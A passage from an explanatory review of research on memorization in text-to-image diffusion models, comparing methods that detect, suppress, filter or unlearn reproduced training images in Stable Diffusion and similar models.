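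*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that, with Stable Diffusion 1's default sampler, memorized prompts often produce broken images with oversharpened edges and damaged textures. Guidance multiplies the already strong effect of a memorized caption, so the image moves too far in one step. The default sampler computes each step from the last four predictions, which carries the error forward. DDIM, a simpler sampler, usually produces clean-looking copies, but its step sizes are also abnormal.

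To detect this, Huang and colleagues record the normal step sizes for 50 ordinary prompts. If δ is the change that one step makes to the image, and normal changes have an average size μ and a standard deviation s, the score is

z = | ‖δ‖ − μ | / s

If normal changes average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 14 has a score of 4. Whether to raise an alarm depends on the highest score across the steps.

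Huang and colleagues compared four detectors on the 500 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts each one detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The attention detector used all the steps, and the others used the first three.

| Sign | One seed | Eight seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven attention | 62% | 70% |
| Effect of the caption on the prediction | 92% | 99% |
| Sharpness | 85% | 99% |
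| Abnormal step size | 92% | 99% |

Detecting copies by abnormal step size works about as well as detecting them by the caption's effect, as expected, since guidance causes both. The results are also far better than those of Joo and colleagues, although both teams used the same 500 memorized prompts. The two teams used different numbers of steps and probably set the threshold with different ordinary prompts, so a provider would have to test a detector on its own users' prompts.

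### Changing the prompt, the attention, the guidance or the noise

A provider that detects a likely copy can refuse the prompt, but users can often get the same picture with a different prompt. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid recreating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts still produced it.

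The simplest way to change the generation is to insert random words so that the prompt no longer matches the caption exactly, but this often leaves the words that trigger the copy in place. To find those words, the same paper calculates how sensitive d is to a small change in each word's embedding. The words with the largest effect are the likely triggers, and they can be symbols or seemingly trivial words. In one example, removing the artist's name did not stop the copying.

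The program can also adjust the embeddings directly before generation starts, changing them in small steps that reduce d at the first noise level. It stops when d reaches a target or after ten steps, so that the prompt keeps most of its meaning. Because the adjustment happens only once, the image can still drift back toward the memorized picture later in generation, as Huang and colleagues show in one case.

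Other methods change the attention. Ren and colleagues' method directs more attention to the start marker and masks the end marker and padding, which summarize the prompt. Kim and No replace the padding with exclamation marks and also set the end marker's embedding to zero. This lowered the similarity to the original copy from 0.14 to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the match between picture and text barely changed, so a provider could apply the method to every prompt without a detector. But replacing the padding only helps if the model fills empty positions with end markers, which version 2.1 does not do.

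Guidance pushes hardest toward a memorized image in the first few steps, so some methods delay it. One method, by Jain and colleagues, first reverses guidance to push the image away from the caption, then switches to normal guidance. Turning guidance off, by setting its scale to 1, does not prevent copying. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the average similarity to the training images was still 0.57, and the caption alone was often enough to produce a close match.

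Han and colleagues' method instead searches for starting noise that weakens the caption's initial effect, so that the image can stop being drawn toward the memorized picture sooner. For a perfectly trained model and a unique caption, no such noise would exist. Actual trained networks are less consistent, so the search can succeed, but in Zhao and colleagues' measurements it raised the time per picture from 7.6 to 12.1 seconds and more than doubled the memory needed.

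### GUARD, step by step

Zhao and colleagues' own method, called GUARD (2026), combines changes to attention and guidance. It repeats the following procedure at every denoising step.

1. The network makes the two usual noise predictions, one without the prompt (ε₀) and one with it (ε₋).
2. For each position in the prompt, the program records the most attention it receives from any part of the image. It flags positions that lie more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average.
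3. The program multiplies the attention scores of the flagged positions by a factor below 1, in the layers where memorized prompts show the most unusual attention. With these weaker scores, the network makes a third prediction (ε₊).
4. The program combines the three predictions and uses the result to remove some of the noise:

guided prediction = ε₀ + s(ε₊ − ε₀) − r(ε₋ − ε₀)

In GUARD, s sets how strongly the prediction is pulled toward the weakened prompt, and r sets how strongly it is pushed away from the original one. Suppose the original prompt moves the prediction by 1 in the direction of the training image, while the weakened prompt moves it by 0.2. With s = 7.5 and r = 1, GUARD moves it by 7.5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.5, compared with 7.5 under ordinary guidance. Without the pull toward ε₊, the push could spoil the picture or take it away from the prompt's subject. Zhao and colleagues also tried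 a paraphrased prompt for the third prediction, but this worked less well.

Their main test used only prompts with a similarity above 0.7 without intervention. For each method and each kind of copy, they chose the settings that gave the lowest similarity while keeping the loss in prompt match below about 15 percent.

| Intervention | Exact copies, version 1.4 | Template copies, version 1.4 | Template copies, version 2.0 |
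|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random words | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Ren and colleagues' attention method | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Changed starting noise | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GUARD | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

GUARD did best on exact copies and on version 2.0, but no method brought template copies in version 1.4 much below 0.5. The settings also differed between columns, but a provider doesn't know in advance which kind of copy a prompt will produce. For exact copies, Zhao and colleagues tried flagging thresholds of only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. With thresholds that low, the method weakens almost any position with above-average attention, so it is less selective than described.

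### A common comparison

Joo and colleagues compared five earlier methods with their own, using all 500 prompts for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, with ten pictures per prompt. They measured each picture's similarity to the training image with SSCD and its match to the prompt with a CLIP score. Every method can reduce similarity further, but this worsens the match, so the table shows each method at the tested setting that brought similarity closest to 0.23.

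| Intervention | Similarity, 1.4 | Prompt match, 1.4 | Similarity, 2.0 | Prompt match, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.264 |
| Random words | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.215 | 0.226 |
| Ren and colleagues' attention method | 0.266 | 0.263 | 0.234 | 0.237 |
| Reversed guidance | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.157 | 0.173 |
| Changed starting noise | 0.227 | 0.265 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
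| Joo and colleagues' method | 0.233 | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.258 |

Their method matches the prompt best on both models. It spreads attention over neighbouring positions in the early steps, doubles the weight of the prompt's own words and reduces the padding to a tenth of its weight. In a separate test without the spreading, similarity was about as low (0.205 against 0.209), but the prompt match was worse. Most of the reduction in copying therefore came from the new weights, which fits Kim and No's finding that the padding carries much of the prompt's content.

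Some loss of prompt match is unavoidable in this comparison, because a memorized picture usually fits its own caption well. The averages also don't show how many copies remain. For version 2.0 the average was only 0.295 without any intervention, which means many of the 219 prompts cannot have been producing close copies. Joo and colleagues also tested their method on another text-to-image model, DeepFloyd IF, and counted template copies directly. These fell from 56 to 29 of 144 pictures, a clear improvement, but about one picture in five was still a copy.

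Intervening only when a detector flags a prompt protects ordinary pictures but misses some copies. With the detector that flagged 58 percent of the memorized prompts, Joo and colleagues' method reduced average similarity from 0.549 to 0.348. Applying the method to every prompt reduced it to 0.208.

The ranking of the methods changes from study to study. With adjusted embeddings, the average similarity for exact copies was 0.12 in Zhao and colleagues' test but 0.51 in Kim and No's, which used 458 prompts that reliably produce exact copies. Zhao and colleagues tuned each method for the lowest similarity, which probably explains much of the difference. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best overall, so an independent comparison with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

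Huang and colleagues report the strongest result. When their detector finds an abnormal step, their program corrects the image without restarting generation. It rescales the estimate of the clean image to a normal magnitude and, in severe cases, also keeps the noisy image and its changes within normal limits. On the 500 prompts, no output had a similarity above 0.5, and the correction added about 0.01 seconds per image.

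This result is surprising given an experiment by Joo and colleagues. When they changed only the size of the guidance, to match its size under a version of their method, similarity fell only from 0.547 to 0.499. When they changed only its direction, similarity fell to 0.343. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues control the sizes of the image and its changes rather than the size of the guidance. Joo and colleagues did not include Huang and colleagues' method in their comparison, and another team should repeat the zero-copy result before providers rely on it.

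The shared list of 500 prompts is another weakness. Kim and No found that some of the prompts produce copies only with certain seeds, while others give badly degraded pictures or match the wrong training image. Only 86 are labeled as producing exact copies of the image paired with the caption. The list also comes from an old model. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.0, only 39 prompts gave a similarity above even 0.3. GUARD lowered the average for those 39 from 0.34 to 0.17, but this is little evidence of how well it works on images that version 3.0 may have memorized under other captions. Nobody has published a comparable list for newer models.

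### Comparing outputs with a reference set

A provider can also check the finished picture against a collection of images and withhold it if it matches one too closely. This works regardless of the user's prompt or how the model came to make the copy. SSCD, which was built to recognize banned images, suits this task.

The storage needed is manageable, since each SSCD descriptor has 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, the descriptors take up about 4 terabytes for two billion images and about 2 gigabytes for a million. But a provider that did not train the model may not have the training images. It would then have to use a list of known memorized images or pictures supplied by rights holders, and the filter would miss copies of any image not on that list.

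False matches become more common as the reference collection grows. Suppose a new picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of falsely matching any given reference image. With a million independent reference images, the filter would wrongly block one picture in a thousand. With two billion, it would wrongly block 86 percent. A full search of the training set therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which misses more copies.

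Template copies need a different comparison, because a changed print or colour can lower SSCD similarity. For DeepFloyd IF, Joo and colleagues used 57 reference images with masks that hide the part that varies, and compared only the rest. A filter could do the same for templates the provider already knows. The studies above use such comparisons only to score outputs, so they do not show how many harmless images a filter would block.

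### Removing images from the weights

Anyone who runs a published model on their own computer can switch off a filter or an intervention. To prevent copying by such models, a developer would have to remove the memorized images from the weights before release.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) presents NeMo, a method for finding the neurons responsible for memorization. NeMo looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to a memorized prompt, tests each one's influence on the copy, and switches off those that contribute to it. The paper reports little effect on the model's other images. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (2024) uses Wanda, which ranks individual weights by their size and the strength of their input signals. The paper finds overlapping neurons for different sets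 of memorized prompts and concludes that memorization occupies a small part of the network that can be removed.

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), including several of NeMo's developers, removed the weights that each method had identified and tested whether the memorized images could still be retrieved. They started from the original caption's embedding and adjusted it in 50 steps to make the altered model denoise the memorized image as well as possible. They counted an image as retrievable if at least one of ten outputs had a similarity above 0.7.

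| Removal method | Retrievable with the original caption | Retrievable with an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

An embedding contains tens of thousands of numbers, so the adjustment itself could in principle have supplied the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by applying the same 50 steps to images that the model had not memorized. At most 2 percent became retrievable, and reliably reproducing such an image took more than 500 steps. Most of the information about the memorized images must therefore have remained in the weights, and the removal had mainly cut the connection between those images and their original captions.

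They also started from 100 random embeddings for a single memorized image, and after adjustment, all 100 made the model reproduce it. These embeddings produced very different activity inside the network, and NeMo and Wanda often selected different weights depending on which embedding was used. Removing 10 percent of the weights with Wanda instead of 1 percent eliminated the images but badly damaged the model.

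*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues that memorization is more localized. The attention heads it selects contain 61 percent of the neurons that NeMo finds, and 77 percent of those in the first few layers. But this agreement concerns the network's response to a known prompt, so the two methods could agree on where a caption's signal enters the network even if the image is stored across many other weights.

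Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success retraining the whole model. They first generated substitute pictures that resembled the memorized images in content and style but differed in detail. During training, they kept searching for embeddings that retrieved the originals and taught the model to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. They also included ordinary training images to preserve the model's general ability. After five passes through the data, the same search retrieved only 2 percent of the memorized images in version 1.4 and 6 percent in version 2.0. The FID of version 1.4 improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6.

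The test used the same kind of search as the training, so a different attack might still recover some images. The developer must also know which images to remove. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose version 1.4 because it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts.
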